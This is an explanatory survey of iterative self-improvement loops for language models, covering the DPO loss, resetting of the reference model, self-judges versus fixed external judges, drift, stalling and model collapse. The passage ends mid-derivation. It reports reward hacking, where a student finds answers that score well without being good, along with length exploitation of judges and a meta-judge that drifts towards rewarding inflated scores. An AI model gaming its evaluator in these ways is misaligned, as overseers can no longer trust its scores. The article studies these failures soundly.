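# Iterative self-improvement of language models on their own outputs: drift, stalling and the fixed external judge

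## The training loop and who judges its outputs

Iterative self-improvement trains a language model on answers that the model itself has written. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge decides which are better, and a training step makes the better ones more likely. The updated model then repeats the process. The main appeal is that nobody has to write or label new data by hand each time. The risk is that the model's mistakes become its training data. A model that has a date wrong will tend to write the wrong date. If the same model also judges the answers, it may well mark that one as better, and the updated model will then repeat the error more often.

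One proposed remedy is to have a strong outside source, which the training does not change, judge the outputs. Such loops are still called self-improvement. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, require only that the loop run without continuing human annotation and that each pass build on earlier ones. Their definition explicitly allows outside teachers, verifiers and reward models, so the word "self" is little guide to where an improvement comes from.

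### One round

A round is one pass through the loop, the student is the model being trained, and the judge is whatever decides between the student's answers. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a round with a user who asks for places to visit in Paris. The student answers twice, and the answers differ because sampling involves chance. One recommends Notre-Dame and describes the cathedral, while the other advises the user to avoid Paris and see the countryside. The judge picks the first. The two answers and the verdict make a preference pair, and a training step shifts the student towards the Notre-Dame answer and away from the other. The same happens for thousands of other prompts, and the updated student writes the answers in the next round.

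Designers can draw prompts from a fixed pool or have a model write new ones. The order in which a language model reads two answers can sway its verdict, so Guo and colleagues present each pair in both orders and average the scores. When the student writes more than two answers, designers must also choose which to pair. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and they leave a prompt out of the round if all its answers score the same.

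Rounds also differ in size. Guo and colleagues update the student after every small batch. *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) collects a whole dataset of answers from the current student and trains on it before sampling again. Training data is on-policy when the answers come from the current student. With large batches, this is strictly true only at the start of a round, because training changes the student but the answers stay the same.

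### The DPO loss

The usual training step in these loops is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). For one preference pair the loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

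Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the better answer and $y_l$ the worse one. The student assigns an answer the probability $\pi_\theta$, and the reference model, an earlier model that stays frozen during the step, assigns it $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The shift $s(y)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more or less probable an answer is under the student than under the reference. The function $\sigma$ maps the gap between the two shifts, multiplied by $\beta$, to a value between 0 and 1, and training pushes that value towards 1. A larger constant $\beta$ keeps the student closer to the reference, because a smaller gap is then enough to reach the same value.

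If the student starts as a copy of the reference, both shifts are zero and $\sigma$ gives 0.5. Suppose training doubles the probability of the Notre-Dame answer and halves that of the countryside answer. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, $\sigma$ rises only to about 0.53, so the pair still influences training almost as strongly as before. To reach 0.9, the odds between the two answers would have to shift by a factor of $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion, though spread over a 200-word answer this is only about 12% a word. With $\beta = 1$, a factor of 9 would be enough.

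Rafailov and colleagues also derive the gradient, the direction in which the loss moves the student. It raises the probability of $y_w$, lowers that of $y_l$, and weights each pair by how wrongly the student still orders it. The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers, so it can fall while both become less probable, provided the probability of $y_l$ falls faster. The judge only chooses which answer to label $y_w$. DPO cannot detect a wrong choice, and if the labels are swapped, the same formula trains the student in the opposite direction.

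The formula comes from an older objective, which maximises the average reward $r(x,y)$ of the student's answers minus $\beta$ times the student's distance from the reference. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models spread their probability identically. The best possible student for that objective is

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

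Rafailov and colleagues rearrange this to express the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities. They then substitute it into the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one answer beats another is $\sigma$ of the difference in their rewards. A normalising constant that is hard to compute cancels, leaving the DPO loss. The distance penalty keeps the student near text on which the reward is accurate and stops it from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

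### Resetting the reference

A loop needs a reference model in every round. According to *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025), alignment practice almost always keeps the initial fine-tuned model as the reference. In iterative DPO, the standard setting instead uses the student from each round as the reference for the next, according to *TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026).

The formula for the best student shows what this changes. If the starting model $\pi_0$ stays the reference and the judge stays the same, every round has the same target, and later rounds only supply fresher data for reaching it. If the reference moves, each round multiplies its own exponential onto the last result, and after $T$ rounds the target is

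$$\pi_T(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\big((r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T)/\beta\big)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward behind the verdicts of round $t$. With one unchanging reward, three rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ have the same target as a single round at $\beta = 0.033$. This assumes that every round reaches its exact optimum, which real training does not, but the direction is right: resetting loosens the hold of the original model a little more each time.

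*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) explains that a constant reference confines the search to a ball around the starting model, while resetting the reference limits the length of each step but not the total distance. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) shows that, at the optimum of a single step, the KL divergence from the reference is at most the gain in average reward divided by $\beta$. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is 10 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). After a reset, the same limit applies to the next round, measured from the new reference.

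Whether the extra freedom helps depends on the judge. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) proves that with one unchanging oracle and exact optimisation in each round, every reset-and-train step that changes the student brings it closer to the optimum implied by that oracle. That optimum matches what the designers want only so far as the oracle is right. If the verdicts are noisy or shifting, the sum in the exponent retains old errors unless later verdicts happen to cancel them. Fu and Xue make the same point about the reference, since a bias in one round's student passes into the next round's objective. Their remedy is a reference merged from all the earlier students. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) resets only when the student's estimated divergence from the reference passes a threshold.

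### Who can be the judge

The judge that takes the fewest resources is a self-judge, where the student grades its own answers, as in Yuan and colleagues' system. This judge changes every round because the student does, and ideally its judging improves along with its answering. The risk is that the same gaps in knowledge can lead the student to make an error and then approve it.

A vote among the student's answers is still a form of self-judging, though it looks more objective. The student solves a problem many times, and the most frequent final answer counts as correct. Since all the votes come from the student, an error it makes most of the time also counts as correct. Voting also needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it doesn't work for open-ended questions such as requests for advice about Paris.

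A reward model is a separate network that scores answers. Developers usually train it once, on people's choices between pairs of answers, and then freeze it. A stronger language model can do the same job from written instructions, without special training. Rosset and colleagues propose this second approach, with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the outside judge.

Some tasks allow an exact check. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) gives the two standard cases, which are checking whether the final answer matches a known solution and whether a program passes its tests. Such a check has no preferences for the student to exploit, but it can miss errors it doesn't test for. An answer key, for example, will accept a correct number that the student reached by faulty reasoning.

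### Three things called "fixed"

Writers use "fixed" for three different arrangements, which causes much confusion. The first is a fixed dataset of preference pairs collected before training, often from another model's answers. The model being trained never has its own outputs judged during training. The original form of DPO works this way.

A reward model that is trained once and then frozen can still score the student's new answers, but as the student changes, those answers look less and less like the examples the reward model was trained on. Wang and colleagues call this "staleness", and Rosset and colleagues warn that it invites reward hacking, in which the student finds answers that score well without being good. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) treats the scores as live feedback, but reports that some researchers class training against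 a frozen reward model as offline, the same as training on a fixed dataset.

In the remaining arrangement, a strong language model judges each round's new answers. Its weights are also frozen, but it brings broader competence than the typical reward model to answers that no one had seen when the loop began, and designers can change its criteria by rewriting its instructions. This is a difference of degree, because a language model's judgment may also fail on text unlike any in its own training.

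A "fixed oracle" is an outside judge that training does not change and that evaluates the student's new answers in every round. It can make mistakes. A frozen reward model meets this definition, but the argument for using a fixed oracle depends on breadth, which such models tend to lack. An answer key also meets the definition, and a correct key stays correct in later rounds.

### Verdicts and answers

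A strong outside model can help as an oracle, which picks the better of the student's answers, or as a teacher, which writes its own. An oracle's verdict on one pair carries at most one bit of information and can only select among answers the student has already written. If every sampled answer recommends a museum that has closed, choosing among them won't correct the error, but a teacher's answer can include the missing fact.

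Rosset and colleagues combine the roles of teacher and judge. For each prompt, they place a teacher's answer, the gold response, among the student's own answers, and the oracle ranks the whole set. When the gold response wins, DPO trains the student towards text it may never have produced, which is a form of imitation. They acknowledge that this makes their method not strictly on-policy. Any gain from such a loop could come from the verdicts, the teacher's text, or both, and separating these effects requires an experiment that removes one of them. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* also distinguishes a teacher that supplies demonstrations from a critic that supplies feedback, and examines which of them accounts for the improvements that others had credited to the feedback stage.

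### Drift, stall and how to measure them

Over many rounds, the model can drift away from what the designers wanted, even if the loop's own score rises. The loop can also stall, meaning that further rounds bring no improvement.

Detecting drift requires a second measurement from outside the loop. A loop score that rises while the independent score stays flat or falls is a sign of drift. When the model judges itself, even the loop score is hard to interpret, because the model changes between rounds and the grades in round 1 and round 3 therefore come from different judges. A fixed oracle applies the same standard in every round, although it still measures only whatever earns a high score from that oracle.

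Other quantities show how far the student has moved from the starting model. One can estimate the KL divergence between the two by sampling the student's answers and averaging each answer's log-probability under the student minus its log-probability under the starting model. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) tracks the model's entropy on the answers it generates for training, relative to round 0; a falling value means that the student spreads its probability over fewer alternatives. Neither quantity shows whether the student has improved, because improvement also moves it away from the starting model.

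*Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) gives a formal criterion for a stall. It divides each round's gain by the amount of data added, smooths the series, and declares a plateau when every value in a window of recent rounds is below a small threshold. A plateau can mean that the student has learned all it can from the loop, but it can also mean that the test has become uninformative and a better one is needed.

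Several of the best-known experiments from 2024 measure progress with AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions. The model under test and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer each instruction, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and the baseline scores 50% against itself by construction. Because longer answers tend to win, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, introduce a length-controlled (LC) win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the verdicts from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then set the length term to zero.

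The length correction is only partial. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) shows that a developer can still shift the LC win rate by several points by telling the model how long its answers should be. The regression also doesn't correct the judge's other biases, such as a preference for lists. If a loop uses GPT-4 as its oracle, the model guiding the training is closely related to the one judging the results, so a model trained to score well with the first will probably score well with the second.

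## Self-Rewarding Language Models: a model that grades its own answers

Yuan and colleagues at Meta and New York University published the best-known self-judging loop in January 2024. They wanted to remove the frozen reward model, mainly because it might limit progress. The amount of human preference data and the quality of human judgment limit such a judge, which cannot improve once frozen. They argue that a model would need better-than-human feedback to surpass people, and that a frozen judge built from human preferences may be unable to provide it.

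"Self-Rewarding Language Models" proposes using one model both to write answers and to grade them. Grading an answer against written criteria is itself an instruction-following task, so training the model to follow instructions might also make it a better grader. Better grades would then produce better preference pairs for the next round of training.

The argument for a ceiling is reasonable, but it doesn't show how high the ceiling is. Recognising the better of two answers is often easier than writing it, so a student may have a lot of room to improve under a judge that never changes. A self-judge is also limited, because it receives no new information about what people want after the initial human data. Any improvement in its judging has to come from knowledge the model already had. Yuan and colleagues expect the effect to saturate in realistic settings.

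### How the loop worked

The student was Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Yuan and colleagues first gave it ordinary supervised training on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, using only answers that human annotators had ranked highest.

To teach the model to grade, Yuan and colleagues also needed examples of written evaluations. Open Assistant doesn't contain any, but it does have prompts with several answers ranked by humans. They had the supervised model grade these answers and kept an evaluation only if its scores put the answers in the same order as the human ranking. This produced 1,630 training examples. The model trained on both sets is M1, the starting point of the loop.

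Under the grading prompt, an answer can earn up to five points, one at a time. The first is for relevance, the second for covering a substantial part of the question, and the third for usefully answering the basic request. The fourth is for a clear, well-organised answer in the manner of an AI assistant, and the fifth for an expert answer that fits the user's question, with nothing superfluous. The model writes a short justification and then the total. No point is specifically for correctness, which affects what the loop can be expected to improve.

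The format of this prompt made a large difference. An earlier prompt also used a five-point scale, but described each level as a separate option, as in a multiple-choice question. Before any training in grading, the model's scores matched the human order in 65.1% of answer pairs with the additive prompt, but only 26.6% with the earlier one.

In each round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and graded each answer three times, because sampled grades vary. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades became a preference pair. The first round trained M1 on 3,964 pairs to produce M2, and the second trained M2 on 6,942 pairs to produce M3. Yuan and colleagues count the supervised stage as one of their three iterations, so the model trained on its own grades only twice.

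The losing answers were necessary. As an alternative to DPO, Yuan and colleagues left them out and expanded the supervised data with 11,254 answers that the model had given perfect scores. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the supervised baseline and lost 30%.

### Gains and warning signs

| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
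| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 57.51 | 54.51 | 53.13 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 35.48 | 33.07 | 31.86 |

The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo doubled in two rounds. In direct comparisons, GPT-4 judged M3 better than M2 in 47.7% of cases and worse in 12.5%, and the rest were ties. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each answer, and saw the same trend. On the leaderboard of early 2024, M3 placed above Claude 2 and one version of GPT-4.

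The model also became a better judge, as the argument for self-rewarding predicts, but most of the improvement came from training on human-filtered evaluations, which raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%. The two self-rewarding rounds together added three percentage points. Agreement was measured on a test set of about 190 instructions.

This makes the experiment a weak test of the case against frozen judges. M1's judgments supplied the labels for the first round and M2's for the second, while M3's weren't used for training. If M1 had judged both rounds, the second-round labels would have come from a judge with 78.7% agreement instead of 80.4%. Yuan and colleagues didn't run that comparison, and the two judges differ so little that it might not have shown much. Showing whether a changing judge beats a frozen one would take more rounds, with the changing judge continuing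 to improve.

Answers also became longer, by 42% in the first round and 64% in the second. The win rates in the table are not corrected for length, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the gain. They leave open whether the model was exploiting its own grading.

Between M1 and M3, scores fell on seven of the nine standard benchmarks, stayed level on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and rose slightly on the other. Yuan and colleagues describe performance as roughly maintained. They point out that five of the tests, including ARC-Challenge, measure which of several given answers the model assigns the highest probability, which is far from what the loop trains. That doesn't explain the falls on GSM8K and Natural Questions, where the model's answer must match the reference answer exactly. M3 still scores above the original Llama 2 on both, so the self-rewarding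 rounds undid part of an earlier gain.

Mathematics and logical reasoning were also among the few categories of AlpacaEval where the win rate did not improve. The researchers infer that their method mainly helps the model make better use of what it already knows. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10, the score for mathematics, code and reasoning rose from 3.83 to 4.17 but remained less than half the score for other subjects.

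### Outside help inside the loop

The loop depended on more outside judgment than its name suggests, because human rankings were essential to the model's grading. When Yuan and colleagues left out the evaluation examples based on these rankings, the model often failed to give a score in the required format, and the scores it did give tended towards 4. Since the method discards ties, the same number of prompts produced only 541 pairs in the first round and 429 in the second. The models trained on these pairs still improved, but they remained far behind those trained with the evaluation examples.

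A separate, fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote the new prompts using examples from the seed data. As a result, the model being trained could not shift its own training towards questions that were easy for it. Yuan and colleagues used a separate model to save time, and in a small check all three of their trained models could also write new prompts.

Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, helped to decide when each round of training should end. The researchers saved a copy of the student every 200 training steps, and Claude 2 compared its answers to 253 validation prompts with those of the previous copy. These comparisons could end the training once more steps no longer helped. Claude 2 never labelled a preference pair, but it still served as a fixed external judge, though one rarely used. Without a run that omits it, it is unclear how much further the student would have drifted if it had relied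 only on its own judgments.

### Training the judge as well

If a model's judging improves only as a by-product of better answering, it may not keep pace with the answers. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) therefore trains the judge directly, starting from the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The same model takes on a third role as meta-judge, comparing two of its own written evaluations of one answer and picking the more accurate one.

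In each round the student writes seven answers per prompt and evaluates each of them eleven times. To train the judge, the method takes the answer whose scores vary most, because the judge is least certain about it. The meta-judge compares that answer's evaluations two at a time, in both orders, and the method uses the results to give each evaluation a chess-style rating. The highest- and lowest-rated evaluations form a preference pair, and DPO trains on these pairs as well as the usual pairs of answers.

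The method also controls answer length. It takes the shortest of the answers scoring near the top as the better one, and the longest of those scoring near the bottom as the worse one. The ordinary self-rewarding run used for comparison has the same control.

| | Self-rewarding: LC win rate | Meta-Rewarding: LC win rate | Self-rewarding: judge's agreement with GPT-4 | Meta-Rewarding: judge's agreement with GPT-4 |
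|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.47% | 25.47% | 51.48% | 51.48% |
| Round 1 | 26.93% | 27.85% | 56.54% | 56.54% |
| Round 2 | 30.38% | 32.66% | 52.67% | 55.05% |
| Round 3 | 34.87% | 35.45% | 55.65% | 58.63% |
| Round 4 | 35.49% | 39.44% | 52.97% | 57.44% |

The baseline's LC win rate rose by ten points while its answers stayed at about 2,000 characters, so self-rewarding can produce gains that don't depend on longer answers, which the first experiment had left open. Its improvement then slowed sharply, with gains of 4.5 points in the third round and 0.6 in the fourth. Its score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder prompts, slipped from 28.2% to 27.3%, which is within the margin of error.

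Meta-Rewarding's score kept rising, but judge training's role in this is less clear than the final figures suggest. After three rounds the two methods were only 0.6 points apart. Nearly all of the final gap opened in the fourth round, when neither method was training its judge. Meta-Rewarding had done so only in the first two rounds, though the better judge may have had a delayed effect. The two runs also used different length-control settings in the fourth round, but the best setting tried for the baseline raised its result only to 35.83%.

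Both judges look surprisingly poor in the table, where random guessing would score 50%. These figures come from 170 pairs of answers, so small differences mean little. The judges did better when they ranked seven answers and picked the best and worst themselves. In the fourth round, their picks matched GPT-4's preference about 64% of the time for both methods, counting ties as half. A weak judge can therefore still provide useful training data if it only has to tell the best answer from the worst.

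The problem of self-approval recurred in the meta-judge, which had its own biases that training made worse. It preferred the evaluation with the higher score 63% of the time at first and almost 98% after one round, so it was in effect rewarding the judge for giving high scores. Two rounds of this training raised the judge's average score from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good answers from better ones. The meta-judge also favoured whichever evaluation came first, a position bias that the paper identifies as an obstacle to further improvement in the third round.

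An outside judge did not always give better results. When the researchers used Starling-RM-34B, a large frozen reward model, to choose the answer pairs in the first round, the LC win rate was 24.63%, below both the starting model and the self-judged student. They suspect this reward model favoured long answers. SPPO, another iterative method on the same base model with a different outside reward model, reached 38.77%, almost the same as Meta-Rewarding after four rounds.

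### Overconfident labels in smaller models

Plain self-rewarding can make a weaker model worse. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2 and Llama 3 models of roughly 7 billion parameters on five benchmarks of science, common sense and mathematics. When models of this size graded answers in writing, their grades were so unreliable that performance fell in the first round. *CREAM* therefore ranked answers by how much more probable each had become relative to the initial model, which is the shift $s(y)$ from the DPO loss.

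They trace the harm to overconfident labels. A model judging its own answers has to pick a winner even when two are equally good, and DPO then trains on this near-random choice as if it were certain. The model learns the accidental preference and may apply it again when it judges the next round. In the plain loop, successive Llama 3 models agreed on the order of only 39% of answer pairs after the first round and 46% after the second, so they can't all be measuring quality well.

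CREAM uses this disagreement to soften the labels. The current model and its predecessor both rank five answers to each prompt. Let $C$ be the share of answer pairs that the two models put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. The training loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)$$

where the second term is the ordinary loss with the labels swapped. If the models always agree, $C$ is 1 and this is ordinary DPO. If they agree half the time, the two terms pull equally hard, and the loss is lowest when the student favours neither answer. In general, training pushes the student's confidence in the label towards $C$ instead of towards 1.

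The table shows average accuracy for Llama 3, starting from the supervised model.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-rewarding | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 | 79.32 | 75.55 | 68.59 |
| CREAM | 80.24 | 81.72 | 83.37 | 83.65 | 83.08 | 82.73 |

The plain loop gained less than a point before it began to fall, and it ended almost 12 points below where it started. CREAM prevented this collapse, but the student stopped improving after the third round and lost about a point over the next two.

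Some of CREAM's advantage comes from smaller training updates. Multiplying the DPO loss by 0.25, which acts much like a lower learning rate, brought the plain loop to 81.32 in the second round. Adding a penalty for moving away from the reference model brought it to 81.81. Both scores are still clearly below CREAM's 83.37.

How it achieves this is less certain. Because $C$ is an average over the whole dataset, it lowers confidence in every label equally, not just the doubtful ones. In the first round $C$ was 0.39, so the formula gave more weight to the swapped labels than to the original ones. Wang, He and colleagues consider this value acceptable, and accuracy did rise in that round, but the rise is very unlikely to have come from trusting the right labels.

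Two successive models can also agree on the same mistake, because they share most of their knowledge. By the second round, their agreement under CREAM was 92%, while the accuracy of their rankings stayed at 70% or below.

Llama 2, the weaker model, gained much more from an outside judge than from grading its own answers. Its average accuracy started at 49.35. Plain self-rewarding lowered it to 40.08 in two rounds, CREAM raised it slightly to 50.51, and an outside reward model raised it to 59.35. The researchers also gave this judge the correct answers to the benchmark tasks' training questions, so the result shows what accurate labels can do more than what a typical reward model would achieve. With the stronger Llama 3, training with the same judge reached 83.09 in the first round but fell to 82.12 in the second, below CREAM, apparently because Llama 3's own rankings were already accurate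 enough to be useful for training.

### A reward hidden in the model's probabilities

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, also derive the judge from the student's probabilities. Their method, DICE, starts with a model already trained with DPO. That training also produces a scoring function, again the shift $s(y)$. DICE uses it to score 16 new answers to each prompt, trains on the best and worst, then repeats this with the updated student.

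This judge takes almost no compute to run, and it was fairly accurate on the student's own answers, agreeing with GPT-4o's choice in 69.8% of 500 pairs. A separate reward model that the researchers trained on the same data agreed in 62.4%, and for another trained on 555,000 preferences the figure was 65.6%. However, in later rounds the score measures how much the previous round raised or lowered the probability of an answer. The loop therefore favours whatever the model has just learned, whether or not that was an improvement.

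DICE has two safeguards. The first is a length penalty, set so that winning and losing answers are about equally long on average. Without it, the winners in the first round were about 1,000 characters longer. The second mixes in pairs from the original preference data to keep the student from forgetting what it learned from them. The best share of old data was half for Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, and a tenth for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

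The old data comes from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored the answers, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *DRIFT*. Chen and colleagues describe it as human preferences. A strong outside judge had therefore shaped the student before the loop began, and the loop reused its scores in every round.

Over the first two rounds, Zephyr's LC win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 12.69% to 20.71%, and Llama 3's from 18.20% to 27.55%. In the third round, the win rates fell to 14.02% and 20.61%, erasing most of the gain. Written self-grading on the same models did no better, ending at 13.95% and 16.86%. Chen and colleagues suggest that reusing the same prompts in every round may have contributed to the decline, and they call continued improvement an open question. The scores fell even though they had chosen some of their training settings based on AlpacaEval results.

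### Self-judging since 2025

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) offers another explanation for the stall, which is that the winning and losing answers become more alike as the student improves. DPO learns from the difference between them, so the training signal shrinks towards zero as their internal representations converge. To keep the two apart, the paper proposes taking the losing answers from an earlier model and the winning ones from a temporary "future" model that has had some extra training.

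A vanishing signal would explain why a loop stops improving, but not why a model gets worse, as Llama 2 did under plain self-rewarding. For a model to get worse, the labels must push it in a wrong direction, or the training must damage skills that the labels don't cover. CREAM's account of noisy labels fits these cases better, though both problems could occur in the same run. Keeping the answers far apart is also risky, because the student may learn to tell an old model's style from a new one's instead of learning what makes an answer good.

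Wang, Li and colleagues agree that converging answers are the problem, but they take the losing answers from outside the loop. DRIFT collects replies that users complained about or asked to have corrected, and pairs each with a new reply that the current student generates with the user's feedback as input. The method assumes that the new reply is better, without having a judge compare the two. It relies on users' messages, and on GPT-4's labelling of them, to identify the bad replies.

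They ran two rounds on Qwen2.5 models, using about 11,000 conversations. The 7-billion-parameter model's LC win rate rose from 39.73% to 42.72%. The 14-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 43.58% to 47.46% in the first round, then fell to 44.93% in the second, so even using losing answers from real users didn't guarantee steady progress.

Later work has had more success with mathematics, where the original loop gained least. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the student judges single steps of a solution instead of the whole. At each step it writes six possible continuations and compares them two at a time. The continuation with the most wins becomes the next step of the solution. It also becomes the better answer in a preference pair, with the continuation that has the fewest wins as the worse answer.

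Judging a solution step by step appears to be much easier than judging it whole. In a check with GPT-4o as the judge, its comparisons of single steps agreed with people 88% of the time, while its scores for whole solutions agreed only 32% of the time.

With step-by-step judging, the average accuracy of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.9% to 60.6% over three rounds. With ordinary self-rewarding, it rose from 57.1% to 58.7% in the first round and then dropped to 55.8%. A 7-billion-parameter model gained 4.4 points with step-by-step judging and 1.2 points with ordinary self-rewarding.

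The average makes the larger model's gain look more reliable than it is. About four-fifths of the gain comes from two small competition sets, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, where the model solved eight more of the combined 70 problems. It gained only about one point on each of the much larger GSM8K and MATH sets. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word, removes the random variation of sampling, but the result is still uncertain because the test is so small.

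The judge in this system also depends heavily on outside models. Zhang and colleagues first trained a step-checking model on PRM800K, a dataset of labelled reasoning steps, and used it to select pairs of good and bad steps. OpenAI's o1 then judged those pairs and explained its judgments, and the researchers kept the ones that matched the checker's verdict. This initial training raised the larger student's judging accuracy from 73.4% to 95.6%. After three rounds of self-rewarding, its accuracy was again 95.6%, while the smaller student's had fallen slightly, from 92.8% to 92.2%. The students became better at mathematics without becoming better judges, so their progress doesn't support the original idea that answering and judging would improve together. Their progress looks more like the result of training under a good judge that changed very little.

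Recent theoretical results are more favourable, but they cover a simpler kind of judge. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop in which the reward is the model's own log-probability for an answer. This reward favours answers to which the model already gives high probability, so training tends to concentrate probability on fewer answers. Guarantees for this loop don't show that a model's written grades of its own answers stay accurate over many rounds.

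So far, these methods have delayed the stall but not overcome it. Meta-Rewarding was still improving after four rounds and step-by-step judging after three, but neither experiment went further. CREAM ran for five rounds and peaked in the third. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey from July 2026, says the most consequential open question in this line of research is whether training a model's own judge removes the circularity or only moves it elsewhere.

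The survey also describes a result by Lin that complicates the case for an outside judge, because it shows that repeated training can ruin a model even without a self-judge's errors. Lin trained models to write code with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method, and rewarded them only when an exact check confirmed the result. Pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, first rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero. Penalties for moving too far from the earlier model didn't prevent this.

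## What repeated self-selection does to a model: the mathematics

Lin's coding models collapsed even though an exact check decided every reward, so a judge's mistakes can't be the only problem in these loops. Repetition may also do damage, and the simplest way to see how much is to remove the judge and train a model on everything it writes.

### Training without a judge

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a degeneration that builds up when each generation of a model learns from the previous generation's output. In early collapse, the model loses the rare parts of the original distribution. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original and usually varies much less.

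The main cause is sampling. Suppose a model answers a question with A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20%, and the next model learns the exact frequencies in a finite set of these answers. Those frequencies will be slightly off, and the next set is drawn from the shifted frequencies. An answer missing from one set never comes back. Shumailov and colleagues show that this process must end with a single answer, and that each answer's chance of surviving equals its original probability. If B is right, the model ends up always right with probability 0.3 and always wrong with probability 0.7. Averaged over many runs, accuracy stays at 30%, but each run loses its variety of answers.

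The paper also tests a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text. After training on the real text, the model had a perplexity of 34. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.) In later generations trained only on generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, but keeping a random 10% of the original data made the increase minor. The generated text came from beam search, which looks for high-probability continuations, so this experiment already included some selection for text with high probability under the model.

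In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on much larger models, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, whose training data is public. In each of three rounds, the model wrote a billion tokens (word pieces) and then continued its pre-training on them. It started each text either without a prompt or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a passage sampled from its original training data.

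| | Start | After 3 rounds, empty prompt | 3-token prompt | 64-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B: average of six benchmarks | 59.9 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 59.0 |
| 7B: perplexity | 11.04 | 11.84 | 11.99 | 12.01 |
| 13B: average of six benchmarks | 65.3 | 63.6 | 63.1 | 63.6 |
| 13B: perplexity | 9.61 | 10.24 | 10.07 | 10.12 |

The decline is slow and much milder than the word "collapse" suggests, but no setting ended with an improvement on either measure. The training settings don't seem to be at fault, because one round of training on a billion tokens of real text raised the smaller model's average to 60.6 and left the larger one's at 65.3. The generated text also got worse: GPT-4o chose real text over text the smaller model generated from an empty prompt in 86% of comparisons in the first round and 98% in the third.

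The researchers also tried a crude form of self-selection for one round, keeping only the third of the text to which the smaller model assigned the highest probability. The average came to 59.8, slightly better than without the filter but no better than the starting model. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that successful self-improvement probably depends on "external intelligence" that people build into the process. Their results support the idea that repetition alone doesn't help, but they didn't test whether external intelligence does, since none of their runs had a judge that could assess quality.

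### Selecting by the model's own probabilities

Now add a self-judge to the question with answers A, B and C, where B is still right. Let the reward be the model's own log-probability for an answer, so that the model prefers whatever it already finds likely. Each round multiplies an answer's probability by $\exp(r/\eta)$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. The constant $\eta$ does the job that $\beta$ does in DPO. The update is

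$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\,\exp\!\big(\log \pi_t(y)/\eta\big) = \pi_t(y)^{\,1+1/\eta}$$

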